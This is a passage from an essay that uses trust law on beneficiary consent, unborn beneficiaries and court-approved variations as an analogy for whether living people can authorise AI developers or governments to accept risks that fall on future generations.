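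A steward of AI could use this argument to treat later generations as having agreed to the decision to go faster, because they will owe their existence to it and most of them will be glad to be alive. The steward would then be treating a guess about how people will feel as permission to act.

Being glad to exist is different from accepting what somebody did to you. Dan is very glad that his mother moved to Lisbon, but he still wants his £200,000. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a slaveholder has agreed to buy it. The child might grow up preferring life as a slave to never having lived, but that would not give the couple permission to sell a child. If being glad to exist counted as acceptance, a steward could leave people in almost any condition, as long as they slightly preferred their lives to never having lived.

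Even if Ann's trustee is confident that Clara will agree next year, he cannot pay this year, because he needs her consent and only has a prediction. An adult who knows all the facts can forgive a trustee afterwards, but there is something to forgive only if he has breached his duty, and he had no right to count on being forgiven. Each person can forgive only on their own behalf, and some of the thousands dying of radiation would surely refuse.

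Parfit's argument does limit the complaints later generations can make. If Mira prefers her life to never having existed, she can't sincerely wish that the government had waited. She can still object that nobody asked her and that the government had no right to gamble with the conditions in which she would live.

### If nobody comes after us

AI might instead leave no later generations. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers outcomes in which most or all people are killed, whether or not anyone intends it. The paper omits extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and it includes an apology in case the omission is a "conceptual or moral failing".

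The two kinds of extinction differ morally, at least as far as victims are concerned. An AI disaster that killed everyone would wrong some eight billion people, and we can explain why without a theory about the unborn. If people gradually stopped having children and the last of them died peacefully in old age, it would be much harder to name a victim. Barrett and Schmidt ask to whom we would have acted unjustly if no later people existed, and they think this difficulty for theories of justice may persist.

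The trust analogy makes this problem worse. If a trustee paid out the whole fund too early with the agreement of Ann, Ben and Clara, and Ann then died without having a third child, nobody would be left to complain, because the child who would have lost out never existed. By the same reasoning, a steward whose gamble impoverished every later generation would wrong all of them, but one whose gamble ended humanity would wrong only the people alive at the time.

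The asymmetry arises because a trustee must provide for any children who are born but has no duty to ensure that any are. *Dilemmas Faced by Trustees of GST Trusts* describes parents who were setting up a multimillion-dollar trust for grandchildren not yet born, with their two sons as trustees. If there were no grandchildren, the money would go to charity. The sons would have to guard the fund for their own possible children, but the trust would not oblige either of them to have any. One son had moral doubts about leaving so much to hypothetical descendants instead of living relatives.

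In the version of the person-affecting view that Barrett and Schmidt describe, bringing new people into existence is neither good nor bad in itself. This explains why a couple who choose not to have children do no wrong to the children they might have had. It also gives a reason to reject an argument that many people find alarming. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people, about 10,000 for everyone alive today, so if each missing life counted as a loss, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh almost anything that living people need.

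Applied strictly, such views imply that Mira has no complaint, since early release was not worse for her. Barrett and Schmidt raise the even stranger possibility that a theory of justice concerned only with avoiding injustice would favour hastening extinction, because a world without people contains no injustice. Few would accept this. Still, someone can reject both conclusions without believing in a duty to create as many people as possible, and the trust rule does not support that duty.

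Person-affecting views don't make extinction acceptable, either. Barrett and Schmidt cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most measures against such catastrophes deserve high priority even if only people alive today count. People disagree about how much risk this rules out, and Nick Bostrom has calculated that existing people might gain from accepting some risk to get advanced AI sooner. But that disagreement is about what is good for living people, and a steward who misjudges it has wronged them.

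People may also have a duty to keep a shared inheritance going. They received their languages, sciences and political institutions from earlier generations, and some philosophers think they should reciprocate by passing these on. Barrett and Schmidt treat this as a form of indirect reciprocity and note that such ties probably weaken over very long periods. A charity is a better model for the duty than a private trust like Ann's, whose trustee can hand over the last pound and stop once the class is closed. If the trustees of the Scarborough almshouses gambled away the endowment, they would betray its purpose, and we could say so without identifying the pensioners who would have lived there in 2150.

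For OpenAI's nonprofit this has some legal force, because an AI system that killed everyone would defeat the purpose of benefiting all of humanity. A government usually has no document committing it to such a purpose, so its case for avoiding extinction has to rest mainly on what it owes the people it might kill and whatever moral weight it gives to the inheritance. If people survive, it is also responsible for the world it leaves them.

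## Checking what the consent of living beneficiaries achieves

A trustee who breaks the terms of a trust has a good defence against any beneficiary who validly agreed to the breach. Consent from living people therefore gives a steward some protection, even if the steward also owes duties to later generations. How much protection it gives depends on whether the consent was valid and who gave it. An English case about a spendthrift naval family raised both questions.

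### The Younghusbands and their bank

When Violet Pauling married Commander Younghusband, she had a fortune and he had almost nothing. A 1919 marriage settlement put her money in trust, with the bank Coutts as the only trustee, so that the family could not spend the capital. Violet would receive the income for life, and her children would normally receive the capital after her death. Coutts could pay a child up to half of their expected share early, but only if Violet agreed in writing and the payment was for the child's benefit.

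The trust held more than £70,000 in June 1948. According to the Court of Appeal in *Re Pauling's Settlement Trusts (No.1)* (1963), the bank paid out over £29,000 of it in the next six years, nominally to the four children, and nothing remained of that money. Much of it had gone into their mother's overdrawn account at the same bank, which the commander largely controlled. The children sued, but they had agreed to most of the payments, so the judges had to decide which of those agreements counted.

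Consent counts only if the person giving it has full capacity. All four children were adults when the bank paid out the disputed sums, but doctors had diagnosed Francis, the eldest, with schizophrenia in 1940. The judges doubted that the bank would have relied on his signature if it had known this. His consent still bound him because the bank did not know, he had taught in a school and studied at university, and his lawyers never argued that he was incapable of managing his affairs.

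The beneficiary must also understand what they are agreeing to. Francis and his brother George took a solicitor's advice and agreed that £2,600 of their money could pay off a loan to their mother. In return, she was to give them life insurance policies, keep up the premiums and pay them interest. The document she signed left out the express promises about premiums and interest, and the sons never saw it. The judges held that the sons' agreement to the plan their solicitor had explained did not cover the deal that replaced it.

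In English law, a beneficiary's consent can prevent them from suing later even if they did not know the transaction was a breach of trust and gained nothing from it. Mr Justice Wilberforce, the trial judge in *Re Pauling's Settlement Trusts* (1962), said it is enough that they fully understand what they are agreeing to and that it would be unfair to let them sue afterwards. American rules can be stricter. The West Virginia Legislature's *Beneficiary's consent, release or ratification*, which enacts section 1009 of the Uniform Trust Code, protects a trustee only if the beneficiary knew their rights and the important facts, and the trustee did not obtain the consent by improper conduct. The Massachusetts General Court's *Beneficiary's consent, release or ratification* does not require the beneficiary to have known their rights, but it does require written consent.

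Consent must also be free from pressure. When a young adult gives money to a parent, English judges presume that the parent used undue influence unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption weakens as the child becomes independent. The Younghusbands' daughter was a first-year Oxford student under 21 when her father began planning how to spend her share. After turning 21, she signed requests for £3,260, most of it supposedly for furniture, knowing that little of it would be spent that way. She told the court that the furniture claims were "silly lies". The judges still made the bank replace the money, less £300 for furniture she had actually bought. The bank knew her age and where the money was going, and she had received no independent advice about these payments.

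By 1953 she was married and living in her own house. She agreed to more payments to her parents, which everyone accepted were breaches of trust, and this time she could recover nothing. George had lost an earlier claim for the same reason. He was 23, an able Cambridge student who understood his rights, when he signed a form letting the bank put £2,000 of his and Francis's money into their mother's account. The judges called that payment "the plainest breach of trust" but still found for the bank.

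By analogy, if the public approved without knowing the important facts about AI, or approved under pressure, its approval would not release a steward even from duties to the people who approved. Approval that met every condition would release the steward from those duties, but not from duties to anyone else.

### One person's consent and another person's claim

Violet Younghusband agreed to every payment, and the fortune was originally hers, but her agreement did not protect the bank from her children's claims. The Court of Appeal considered each child's consent separately, as a defence to that child's claim over money paid in his or her name. The judges said "different considerations" would have applied if a beneficiary had sued over money paid to somebody else. They also said that before paying one child early, a trustee must weigh the rights of those who "may hereafter become interested"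 in the trust.

In *Fletcher v Collis* (1905), English judges settled that a beneficiary who consents to a breach of trust gives up only his own claim. A husband was entitled to the income from a fund for life, followed by his wife, and their children would eventually receive the capital. With the husband's consent, the trustee sold the investments and gave the proceeds to the wife, who spent them. The children's side sued, and the trustee had to replace the capital. The husband had no right to the income from the replacement money because he had agreed to the payment to his wife, so that income went to the trustee's estate for as long as he lived.

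Consent by a majority of beneficiaries does not bind the rest. Sanders's *An Essay on Uses and Trusts*, an English treatise of 1824, reports Lord Thurlow's view that if a trustee for creditors buys the trust property himself and most of the creditors confirm the purchase, the others can still object.

The vLex headnote to *Cooper v Greene*, a nineteenth-century case, gives the tentative view that a beneficiary waiting for a future share does not approve a clear breach merely by knowing about it and doing nothing. There is even less reason to infer approval from an unborn beneficiary, who cannot know about the breach.

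### Who pays for the failed restaurant?

Suppose a trustee holds £1,000,000. Ruth receives the income for life, and her children will share the capital equally when she dies. She has one adult son, Sam, and may have more children. The trust's terms forbid investing in private businesses, but Ruth writes to the trustee asking him to put £400,000 into a friend's restaurant. He does, and the restaurant goes bankrupt.

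Ruth cannot sue, because she asked for the investment and knew what it was. Sam can, and so can someone a court appoints to represent any future children. The trustee must put £400,000 of his own money into the fund to restore it to £1,000,000.

If the fund earns 4% a year, the £600,000 that survived produces £24,000 for Ruth. The £400,000 that the trustee has put back produces another £16,000. Under *Fletcher v Collis* she cannot claim the £16,000, so the trustee keeps it while she is alive.

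The trustee can also ask a court to take Ruth's £24,000. Under section 62 of the *Trustee Act 1925*, a court can "impound" a beneficiary's interest, that is, use it to compensate the trustee, if the beneficiary asked for the breach or consented to it in writing. The idea is older than the statute. Sanders quotes Lord Hardwicke, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, as saying that the loss should fall first on the beneficiary who approved the breach.

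If the court takes all of Ruth's income from the trust, the trustee recovers £40,000 a year. After ten years Ruth will have covered the whole loss, ignoring interest. If she dies after three, she will have covered £120,000 and the trustee must bear the other £280,000. Her children share £1,000,000 either way.

The court does not have to make this order, and Ruth would have a better defence if she had asked for something the trust allowed. In *Re Somerset* (1894), a beneficiary had asked his trustees to lend money on a particular property, and they lent more than the property could safely secure. The court refused to impound his interest because he had left them to judge how much to lend. By analogy, someone who votes for faster AI usually leaves a company or government to judge whether each system is safe, so a steward that judges carelessly can hardly claim that the voter asked it to.

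Suppose that Sam had also agreed to the restaurant in writing, knowing all the facts, and that Ruth later has a daughter, Tessa. Tessa's half of the capital should be £500,000, but she will get only £300,000 if nobody replaces the loss. Sam has given up any complaint about his £200,000 of the loss, but the trustee still owes Tessa her £200,000. Sam's consent covers less of the loss if Ruth has more children. If she has three more instead of one, each child's part of the loss is £100,000, so Sam's consent covers only that amount and the trustee owes the other three £300,000 in total.

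If humanity lasts, most of the people affected by decisions about advanced AI have not been born yet. If a steward owes them anything like what the trustee owes Tessa, then even unanimous approval from everyone alive would cover only a small part of what the steward might owe.

The two cases also differ in whether the loss can be repaired. The trustee can replace £400,000, and Tessa need never notice that it was missing. A steward whose AI system left people in 2150 under rulers they could not remove would probably have no way to restore what they had lost. The people who had approved the risk would be dead, so nobody could recover compensation from them either. Later generations would have to rely on the steward refusing to take the risk.

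### Trustees for a son not yet born

Some English trustees had the specific job of refusing living beneficiaries. The University of Nottingham explains that from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, most large landed families in England and Wales tied up their estates to preserve them for future generations, usually through a strict settlement. A father would own the land only for his lifetime, and it would then go to his eldest son, who was often not yet born. If the father never had a son, the land would go to somebody else, perhaps a cousin.

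At first, the father and the cousin could easily cheat the unborn son. The common law required somebody to be in possession of land at every moment, so the son's interest could survive only if his father's interest lasted until he was born. If the father sold his interest to the cousin before then, the cousin's two interests merged into complete ownership. This destroyed the son's interest, and his later birth did not revive it. The father and the cousin could get the same result by selling together to an outsider. Either way, everyone alive with an interest in the land had agreed to the sale, and only the unborn son lost by it.

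Lawyers responded by adding trustees "to preserve contingent remainders", the term for interests like the son's. Williams describes how this worked in *Principles Of The Law Of Real Property*, a nineteenth-century textbook. The settlement gave the trustees an interest that would begin if the father's ended early and last for the rest of his life. This interest came between the father's and the cousin's, so the two could not merge. The father still received the rents, but he and the cousin could no longer destroy the son's interest without the trustees' help.

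Such trustees existed by 1600. According to the Ames Foundation's *English Legal History*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, courts of equity did not firmly uphold the arrangement until *Mansell v. Mansell* in 1732. Sanders cites *Mansell* for the rule that trustees who joined in a transfer to destroy these interests generally committed a breach of trust. This was so even if nobody had given anything in return for the settlement.

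Of these cases, *Mansell* is the closest to the question about AI. The trustees' help was useful to the father and the cousin only because both wanted the sale, so their agreement could hardly excuse the trustees for helping. A company board or government that controls an advanced AI system may be in the same position as the trustees. Living people who want to take a risk that would fall on later generations cannot take it unless the steward cooperates.

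The protection had limits. Courts sometimes ordered trustees to help destroy an unborn person's interest, and Sanders advised trustees to get a court's directions before agreeing to do so. The protection also stopped mattering once the son reached 21 and could decide for himself, because he and his father could then break the settlement together. In the Ames Foundation's account, a typical son wanted money for the London social season, and his father gave it on condition that they first visit the family solicitor and tie the land up again for the next unborn heir. The son had little to bargain with, and a judge in the Younghusbands' case might have asked how free his consent was. Still, his signature at 21 allowed the settlement to be broken, which the adults in the family could not properly have done before he was born, even if they all agreed.

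An Act of 1845 made these trustees unnecessary, because a sale by the father no longer destroyed his son's interest. Families who gave trustees the whole legal ownership of the land had never needed the extra protection because, as Williams notes, nothing the father did with his own interest could affect his son's.

### Can parents give up their children's claims?

A waiver is a decision by the person who holds a claim not to pursue it. Ruth can waive her claim over the restaurant and Sam can waive his. The trustee could say that they also waived Tessa's only if he could explain how they came to hold it, and he could only point out that they were alive before she was. If Sam and Tessa had both been adults when the trustee bought into the restaurant, Sam would still have been older, and nobody would think that his age allowed him to sign away her £200,000.

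Parents are the obvious counterexample, since they make decisions that bind their children. A mother can agree to an operation that might kill her six-year-old, and if it goes wrong despite the surgeon's care, the child cannot sue merely because she did not consent herself. But the mother, like any guardian, has this power only so that she can look after the child. It does not come from being born first, since every older neighbour would then have it too.

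She has also consented only to the risk that remains when a surgeon operates properly, not to his operating drunk. Similarly, living people have to make decisions about AI that will affect people not yet born, and a steward may have good reason to act on those decisions, but they do not excuse the steward from taking care.

Judges have usually been stricter when a parent deals with a child's money. Lord Thurlow said that trustees should not spend a child's trust income on the child's upkeep while the father was alive, because this would in effect be a gift to the father. Sanders adds that the rule applied only if the parent could afford to support the child.

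American courts have disagreed about whether parents can give up a child's right to sue before an injury. In *Scott v. Pacific West Mountain Resort* (1992), a 12-year-old was badly hurt after his parents signed a form excusing a ski school from liability. The Washington Supreme Court held that the form could bar the parents' own claims but not their son's, which is broadly consistent with *Fletcher v Collis*. Six years later, in *Zivich v. Mentor Soccer Club*, the Ohio Supreme Court held that a mother's signature barred her seven-year-old's claim against a volunteer-run football club.

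The Ohio case shows that a legal system can let one person waive another's claim, so the rule that only the holder of a claim can waive it is not logically necessary. But the Ohio judges relied on a parent's authority to make choices for a child and on the public benefit of protecting volunteers who run children's sport. They did not suggest that any adult could waive any child's claim.

A parent's decision is also easier to trust when parent and child stand to gain or lose together. Living people and later generations would both benefit from medicines that AI helped to discover sooner, so supporters of faster AI are in a different position from Commander Younghusband, who spent other people's money. But they might still enjoy most of the early benefits while later generations bear more of the lasting risks. Some American statutes let parents bind even their unborn children, but only where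 their interests do not conflict, and the commander would not have met that condition.

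## Asking a court to consent for the unborn

Ann cannot consent for a third child, but English judges have been able to do so since 1958. Their consent is called court approval. In 1954, the House of Lords had decided that judges lacked this power, in a case where nobody in the family objected.

### The Chapmans' tax bill

In 1944 Sir Robert Chapman and his wife put money in trust for the children of their son Robert. In 1950 Lady Chapman added a second trust for the same grandchildren and a third for the family of another son, Nicholas. The first two trusts let the trustees spend the income on whichever grandchildren they chose. Advisers later warned that, largely because of this clause, the family would owe estate duty when the grandparents died. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), the three funds were worth about £77,000 and the duty would come to nearly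 £30,000.

The family wanted to move the money into a new trust without the clause, and all the adults agreed. The plan would probably have left Robert's three children better off, but they were too young to consent. They were 12, 9 and 7 when the Lords ruled. Robert might also have had more children, so the family asked the court to consent for the living children and any born later.

Two other families had brought similar plans, and nobody opposed any of the three. The Court of Appeal thought it should hear the other side, so it suggested that the Attorney-General's office supply a barrister. A Mr Buckley argued against the plans in both courts as *amicus curiae*, a lawyer who assists the judges instead of representing a party. Counsel told the Lords that judges had been approving such plans in private for years, and Lord Simonds, the Lord Chancellor, had heard that he had once done so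 himself. Buckley argued successfully that judges lacked this power, an objection nobody seemed to have raised in the earlier cases the Lords knew of.

Lord Simonds thought a court's job was to make trustees carry out a trust, and to guide, protect or penalise them as necessary. It was not to change the trust because a child would gain. If a child's benefit were enough, a judge could overrule a settlor who was still alive and protesting, as the family's own barrister had to admit. If judges ought to have such a power, Parliament could give it to them. Lord Simonds found only four situations in which a court could already step in:

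- It could turn a child's land into money or investments, or the reverse.
- It could pay for a beneficiary's upkeep from income that the settlor had wanted the trustees to save.
- It could authorise a forbidden transaction to rescue trust property from loss, which lawyers call salvage.
- It could approve a compromise for a child in a genuine dispute about rights.

The family relied mainly on the last of these, arguing that "compromise" could include any bargain that suited everyone. Lord Morton saw no limit to such a power. He predicted a "most undignified game of chess", in which Parliament would tax the altered trusts and families would return to court to alter them again. Lord Cohen would have let judges approve some bargains without a dispute, such as one between a widow living on the income and the children waiting for the capital. He still rejected the Chapmans' plan because it only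 rearranged the grandchildren's rights among themselves, so one might gain what another lost.

Lord Oaksey agreed with the result, but "with the greatest hesitation". If the grandchildren had all been adults and no more could be born, they could have ended the trust and avoided the tax. Because they were children, the rule that protected them was going to cost them money. His worry applies by analogy to AI. If nobody could agree to anything on behalf of later generations, those generations might lose things they would gladly have accepted.

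### Parliament's answer

Parliament gave judges the missing power in the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*. Under section 1, a court may approve a variation on behalf of:

- children, and adults who lack mental capacity;
- people who may become beneficiaries by later fitting a description, such as "Ben's wife" when Ben is single;
- anyone unborn;
- people who might benefit under a protective trust, which typically replaces a beneficiary's fixed income with payments at the trustees' discretion if, for example, he goes bankrupt.

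For everyone except the last group, the judge must find that the variation would benefit that person. Even then the judge can refuse, since under the Act a court "may if it thinks fit" approve the variation.

The judge gives the missing consents rather than imposing the new terms, and the competent adults consent for themselves. XXIV Old Buildings' *The Variation of Trusts* (2017), a paper by three barristers, quotes Lord Justice Mummery, who called the power "a statutory extension of the consent principle" from *Saunders v. Vautier*. If Clara refuses, the judge cannot consent for her, however good the plan or unreasonable her refusal.

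Some courts have gone further. Bermuda has a statute much like the English Act, but in 2011 its chief justice read another section of the same law as letting judges change beneficiaries' shares whenever this was "expedient". On that reading, neither the consent of the competent adults nor a benefit to the unborn is strictly necessary. Barristers at XXIV Old Buildings doubted that Bermuda's legislators meant this, because it would make the section modelled on the English Act almost redundant.

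### Is there a benefit?

The benefit is usually money, often a tax saving. But judges have refused some plans that would save tax and approved some that give children less freedom with their money.

In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), a settlor who had moved to Jersey asked the Court of Appeal to let him move his trust there too. The move would have saved tax, but the court refused. Lord Denning said the court's function was "to protect those who cannot protect themselves". He thought many things in life were more worthwhile than money, and that uprooting children from England just to avoid tax was not good for them.

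In *Re Holt's Settlement* (1969), Mr Justice Megarry approved a plan that made children wait longer for their money, so that they could settle into adult life before they had enough income to stop working. Daniel Vautier had gone to court to escape a delay of this kind, but he was an adult deciding for himself. For someone who cannot decide, a delay can itself be a benefit, and this matters by analogy for AI.

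Delaying an inheritance doesn't necessarily benefit the heir, either. In *Wright and Another v Gater and Others* (2011), relatives of a three-year-old heir proposed to postpone his inheritance and save tax. Mr Justice Norris refused the first version because nobody could predict that the boy would still need protection at 18. The proposal also amounted to a new trust, and the Act allows only variations. He approved a revised version.

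Judges have also counted family harmony as a benefit, and even relief from a moral obligation that the person would have felt. A judge could use this reasoning to justify almost any sacrifice by supposing that the unborn are generous, but courts have set some limits. The High Court's *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn* (2026) recounts a Jersey case about a sheikh who owed a former employer some $687 million for embezzlement. The employer asked for the $18 million in his family trust, arguing partly that repaying some of the debt would benefit the sheikh by making him "confront his dishonesty". The Jersey courts did not think this improved his position in any real way. That case concerned a trustee's power to spend money for a beneficiary's benefit, but the same limit seems right when a court varies a trust.

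### Would a prudent adult take the risk?

Few plans are certain to leave a child better off. In *Re Cohen's Will Trusts* (1959), the High Court held that a judge should be prepared to take a risk for a child if an adult would take it.

Suppose Ann can have no more children, Ben is an adult and Clara is ten. If nothing changes, Clara will receive £300,000 when Ann dies. The family proposes to divide the £600,000 equally among the three of them now, with trustees investing Clara's £200,000 until she grows up. Ignoring tax and inflation, if her share earns 4% a year and she leaves it invested, it will be worth about £308,000 after 11 years and £649,000 after 30. But if Ann dies after two years, Clara will have only about £216,000, so the plan will have cost her nearly £84,000.

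An adult in Clara's position would probably accept if Ann were 45 and healthy. She would also want insurance. A policy paying £100,000 if Ann died within 11 years would remove most of the risk, and Ann and Ben could pay for it out of their shares. XXIV Old Buildings report that a court will very likely want insurance to reduce the risk to those it is consenting for. Insurance suits Clara's case because she can lose only money.

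The judge considers whether a reasonable adult would take the risk, so one relative's willingness to take it is not decisive. Ben might happily bet his own inheritance on his mother's health, but the judge has to decide whether the bet is sensible for Clara.

### Every possible child, or children in general?

A plan can benefit most future children but harm one of them. The trust in *Re Cohen's Settlement Trusts* (1965), a different case from the 1959 one, left capital to the grandchildren who were alive when a life interest ended. The family wanted to use a fixed date instead. Any grandchild born after that date but before the life interest ended would have lost a share and gained nothing. The judge refused to approve the change because he had to consider each possible member of the class, not just the class as a whole.

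A court may have to assume that such a child will be born, even if the family thinks this unlikely. The High Court case *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020) is an extreme example. James Cayzer-Colvin was 55 and had two adult daughters. A third child would share in one of the family's funds only if born before the elder daughter turned 25, which was less than five months away. Master Teverson, who heard the case, held that he must assume this child would be born, "however unlikely that may be", and then consider the circumstances in which the child would probably grow up.

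He still approved the variation. It would stop the child from ever owning a share outright, but both daughters, as adults who could choose for themselves, had agreed to give up the same right. Other changes would also make up for the loss.

The judge has to assume that the unborn child will be born, however unlikely that is. In the earlier example where Ann might still have a third child, suppose the chance is 1 in 50 and the child's share would be £200,000. Someone might value the child's interest at £4,000 and think it generous to set aside £10,000. But the plan fails, because the child would receive £10,000 instead of £200,000.

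Ann's family could instead insure against the small chance of a later birth. An insurer might charge not much more than £4,000 for a policy that paid any later child the full share they would have had. If it paid at 18, instead of making the child wait until Ann died, the child would gain, and a judge could reasonably consent. The small chance of a birth makes the insurance cheaper, but it doesn't entitle the family to leave the child out.

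Judges have not always been so careful. The barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings criticise *A v B*, a 2016 case about extending three family trusts. The possible beneficiaries included a very wide group of relatives and charities, and for one fund perhaps "everyone else in the world". Mr Justice Warren approved the plan without asking the adults in this wider group to consent or working out what each unborn member would gain. He thought it highly unlikely that any of them would ever receive anything. The trustees were also going to give up their power to benefit the wider group before the variation took effect, so nobody in it would still be a beneficiary by then. The barristers thought this looked like a way round the Act and warned that weaker protection could "empower the strong and obliterate the weak".

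In the High Court case *Susan Mary Harvey & Anor v Pamela Van Hoorn* (2023), the trustees could choose whom to benefit from among the descendants of the settlor's parents and those descendants' spouses. All the adults in the group consented in writing, and a separate barrister wrote an opinion on the position of the unborn. The judge held that even people whom trustees might choose have an interest under the trust, partly because they can block an arrangement under *Saunders v. Vautier*. He therefore had power to consent for the minors in the group, as he plainly did for the unborn.

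*A v B* is of only limited help to a steward who wants to disregard very remote people. Like the stranger in the Guernsey case, the relatives had only a hope that a trustee might pick them.

### Would someone with a veto ask for more?

A judge can refuse a plan even if it leaves every unborn person a little better off, at a risk that any sensible adult would accept. In *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts* (1964), the actuaries' figures showed that the children and unborn beneficiaries would gain, but Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas said he also had to consider how much everyone else would gain and each side's "bargaining strength".

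An actuarial value is roughly the average of what someone might receive, giving more weight to likelier outcomes and less to money that arrives later. *Goulding v James* (1996) shows how small it can be. Violet Froud had left most of her estate in trust for her daughter June for life, and then for her grandson Marcus if he reached 40. If he died before then, his children would take the capital, but he had none yet. June and Marcus proposed to take 45% each and set aside the remaining 10% for any children he might have. The actuarial value of those children's interest is usually given as 1.85% of the estate.

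On an estate of £1,000,000, the unborn great-grandchildren would be exchanging an interest worth £18,500 for a fund of £100,000, more than five times as much. Most adults would accept that exchange, although one of the great-grandchildren could still lose badly by it. If Marcus died at 39 leaving a daughter, she would have the £100,000 instead of the whole £1,000,000 after June's death. But most men live past 40, so she would have been unlikely to get the million even if she was certain to be born.

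The first judge refused to approve the plan because it went against Mrs Froud's wishes. She had distrusted her son-in-law and deliberately kept the capital out of June's hands. The Court of Appeal approved the plan. June and Marcus were adults who could give up or exchange their own interests whatever Mrs Froud had wanted, and her reasons for restricting them had little to do with whether the deal was good for Marcus's children. A court like the one that turned Adelbert Claflin away in Massachusetts might well have given her reasons more weight.

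Suppose a plan would save a family £300,000 in tax, and the family offers the unborn beneficiaries £20,000 for an interest worth £18,500. The unborn beneficiaries would gain £1,500 and the adults £298,500. The adults cannot save any of the tax without the unborn beneficiaries' consent. A competent adult with that veto would notice this and ask for far more than £1,500, and a judge consenting for the unborn should notice it too. The judge can adjourn the hearing while the family improves its offer, and XXIV Old Buildings say such adjournments are not uncommon.

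Even if faster AI would leave later generations better off, as its supporters might argue, that answers only the first of the judge's questions. By analogy with *Van Gruisen*, someone bargaining on behalf of later generations would also ask how much of the benefit the living were keeping, and what the living could offer later generations in return for taking the risk.

### Finding someone to disagree

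A judge can imagine what an unborn person would bargain for, but it helps to hear somebody argue for it. The barristers at XXIV Old Buildings observe that a court asked to vary a trust rarely hears such an argument, because trustees try to stay neutral and the relatives promoting a plan may already have persuaded the others to support it, or at least to keep quiet. Buckley was needed in the Chapmans' case for much the same reason.

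Courts now often have someone to represent absent beneficiaries. In the High Court's *John Michael Wythe & Ors v Andrea Zavos* (2024), the trustees of eleven funds of the Portman Estate named Zavos as a defendant to represent unborn beneficiaries. The High Court went further in the *Cator* case, which concerned Longleat, the Marquess of Bath's estate. The trustees wanted to let the Marquess add his second son, Henry, to the family trusts. Henry was his parents' genetic child, but a surrogate had given birth to him, so he might not count as a son under the old definitions in the trust documents. The court made Caroline Miller a party to represent the beneficiaries who might lose from Henry's addition and to put the arguments against the trustees.

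Her barrister argued that Henry would benefit and his father would not, so the trustees had no power to do it. The judge disagreed, but only after hearing what he described as everything that could properly be said for the people she represented. He also noted that his decision could bind them because both sides had argued it. It could not bind Henry, who was not a party.

Later generations have no such representative when a company decides whether to release an AI system, and it is hard to say who could take the court's role.

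### When the unborn can lose everything

These tests apply when somebody wants to change a trust. But a trustee who uses a power already in the trust may leave the unborn with nothing, as the High Court's *SwissIndependent Trustees SA v Robert Sofer & Ors* (2024) shows.

Hyman Sofer, who died in 2016, had put his wealth into a group of trusts. He had two children, Robert and Tamara. Tamara had three adult children and, by 2019, nine young grandchildren. The trustee could choose which family members received anything. It had already paid out most of the money and planned to distribute the last A$7.5 million or so to Robert, Tamara and Tamara's children by the end of 2026. In 2023 it decided to pay them immediately and close the trusts. Tamara's grandchildren and anyone born later would receive nothing.

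The trustee asked the court to "bless" the decision. English trustees can do this when a decision is within their powers but particularly important. Once the court has blessed a decision, the beneficiaries can no longer claim that it was a breach of trust. The judge was Paul Matthews, who as a scholar had defended *Saunders v. Vautier* on grounds of ownership. He asked whether the trustee had really formed the opinion that it should wind up the trusts, whether a reasonable trustee could have formed it, and whether a conflict of interest had affected it.

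The trustee had sensible reasons for the proposal. Some of the adults needed money, the trusts were expensive to run, and the family had already been through hostile litigation. The adults also said they meant to pass their wealth down, so the children might benefit eventually, though the judge noted that depending on parents or grandparents is different from depending on an independent trustee. A representative for the young and unborn beneficiaries did not support the proposal but saw no legal ground to oppose it, and the judge approved it.

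The judge pointed out that this was not a case under the 1958 Act. If it had been, he would have had to decide whether the plan benefited the people who were losing their chance of a payment, and it is hard to see how he could have approved it. Here he only had to decide whether the trustee was using its powers lawfully.

| | Changing the trust | Using a discretion |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the terms? | They change | They stay the same |
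| Who decides? | Every competent beneficiary, with a judge consenting for the rest | The trustee |
| What does an English judge ask? | Whether the change benefits the people he is consenting for | Whether a reasonable trustee could make this decision, free of any conflict of interest |
| Can the unborn end up with nothing? | Not without some other benefit to them | Yes, if the trust allows it |

The judge announced his decision at the hearing in October 2023, and nobody there needed his reasons urgently. He wrote them up the following June to explain to beneficiaries who were too young to understand, or who did not exist yet, why the trustee could lawfully eliminate their interests. He hoped the delay had not caused any inconvenience, since most of his readers would come later.

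Ann's trustee could not follow this example because Ann's trust, unlike Hyman Sofer's trusts, does not let the trustee leave people out. A judge therefore could not approve paying everything to Ben and Clara as a use of discretion.

A steward of AI needs to know which of these two things it is doing. Suppose a company board concludes, after a careful review, that releasing a powerful system now would serve its mission better than waiting. By analogy, the board is using a discretion. It may be wrong, and some people born later may be worse off, but it doesn't need their consent to make a judgement that is left to it under its mission.

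Now suppose the board's own review finds that the release is riskier than its mission permits, and the board goes ahead because most voters want it to. The board is asking the living to change its duty, and if it also owes that duty to later generations, nobody has consented for them. It cannot avoid this by calling the decision discretionary, any more than Ann's trustee could. Even if the decision really is discretionary, the board must still answer the judge's question about conflicts of interest. The judge in the Sofer case found none affecting the trustee, but a board whose shareholders would profit from an early release would have more to explain.

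## Testing whether the living can speak for the unborn about AI

An English judge can consent for Ann's possible third child. In much of the United States, a living relative may be able to do so instead, often without going to court, under a doctrine called virtual representation. It lets a living person bind an unborn one who has the same interest, if their interests do not conflict. This is the strongest exception to the rule that every beneficiary must consent. American legislatures wrote it for trusts, and it gives nobody the power to speak for later generations about AI. But if living people and later generations would want the same pace of AI, we could reasonably treat what the living want as good evidence of what later generations would accept.

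### Who may speak for an unborn beneficiary

The idea comes from lawsuits. A judgment could bind somebody who had not been in court if a person with closely aligned interests had argued the case properly, as PTM Trust and Estate Law's *Fla. Stat. § 736.0304*, a commentary on Florida's trust code, explains. The Uniform Trust Code extends this to notices and consents outside court. Three of its sections matter here:

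- Section 303 lets people such as guardians and trustees bind those they are responsible for. According to the Colorado Bar Association, it also lets a parent bind a minor or unborn child.
- Section 304 covers an unborn person whom nobody else represents. Anyone with a "substantially identical interest" in the particular question can bind that person.
- Section 305 lets a court appoint a representative. PTM Trust and Estate Law's *Fla. Stat. § 736.0305* notes that the court may do this even if somebody else could already do the job.

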